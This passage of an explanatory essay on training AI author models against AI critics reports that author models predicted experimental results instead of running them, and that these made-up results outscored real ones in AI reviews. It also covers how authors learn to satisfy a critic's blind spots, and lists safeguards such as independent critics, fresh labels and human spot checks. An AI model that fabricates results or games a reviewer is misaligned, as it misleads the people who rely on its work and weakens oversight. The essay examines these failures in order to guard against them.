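To save time, the author models predicted the results of their experiments instead of running them. Papers with made-up results therefore beat papers with real ones in the reviews. A reward based on these reviews would give an author no reason to run an experiment, and a reviewer who sees only the text can't easily tell when results are made up.

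But when the author models revised low-scoring papers in response to the AI reviews, human judges also found the papers improved, so following an AI critic's advice can produce real gains. This doesn't refute Bowkis and colleagues, because the author models only followed written feedback for a few rounds. They weren't trained on the scores, and it is through such training that they would learn what the reviewer overlooks.

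DeepSeek trained an author model on a critic's scores. Experts judged that the model's proofs fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and they gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition. Proofs are a favourable case, though, because experts can check every step. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks, where experts might make the same mistakes as the critic.

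One proposal is to test methods on research problems that were solved after the models' training data ended, so that only the testers know the answers. A trainer could have an author model work on such problems before and after training against a critic, and measure the share of correct conclusions each time. If the critic's approval rises much faster than that share, the author model is learning to satisfy the critic.

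### Keeping the critic independent

The simplest precaution is to use a critic from a different model family than the author. This should make the critic less likely to favour text because it is familiar, but it won't remove mistakes that both models make. The three AI reviewers in Kim and colleagues' study came from three different companies, and their points still overlapped far more than those of human reviewers.

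The critic also needs fresh labels on the author's latest work, because training makes the author more likely to make errors the critic hasn't learned to catch. DeepSeek retrained its verifier on new proofs from the generator, and training a critic adversarially against an author serves the same purpose. But in DeepSeek's last two rounds the verifier labelled the proofs itself, so the new labels weren't independent of it.

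That leaves checks by people whose verdicts never enter the reward, since the author would otherwise start adapting to their mistakes too. The sample doesn't have to be huge. If 10% of an author's papers contain a serious hidden error and an expert who checks a paper always finds it, checking 30 papers gives a 96% chance of finding at least one. If the expert finds such errors only half the time, the chance is still 79%. But if all experts in the field overlook the error, checking more papers won't help, and only a problem with an independently known answer can reveal it.
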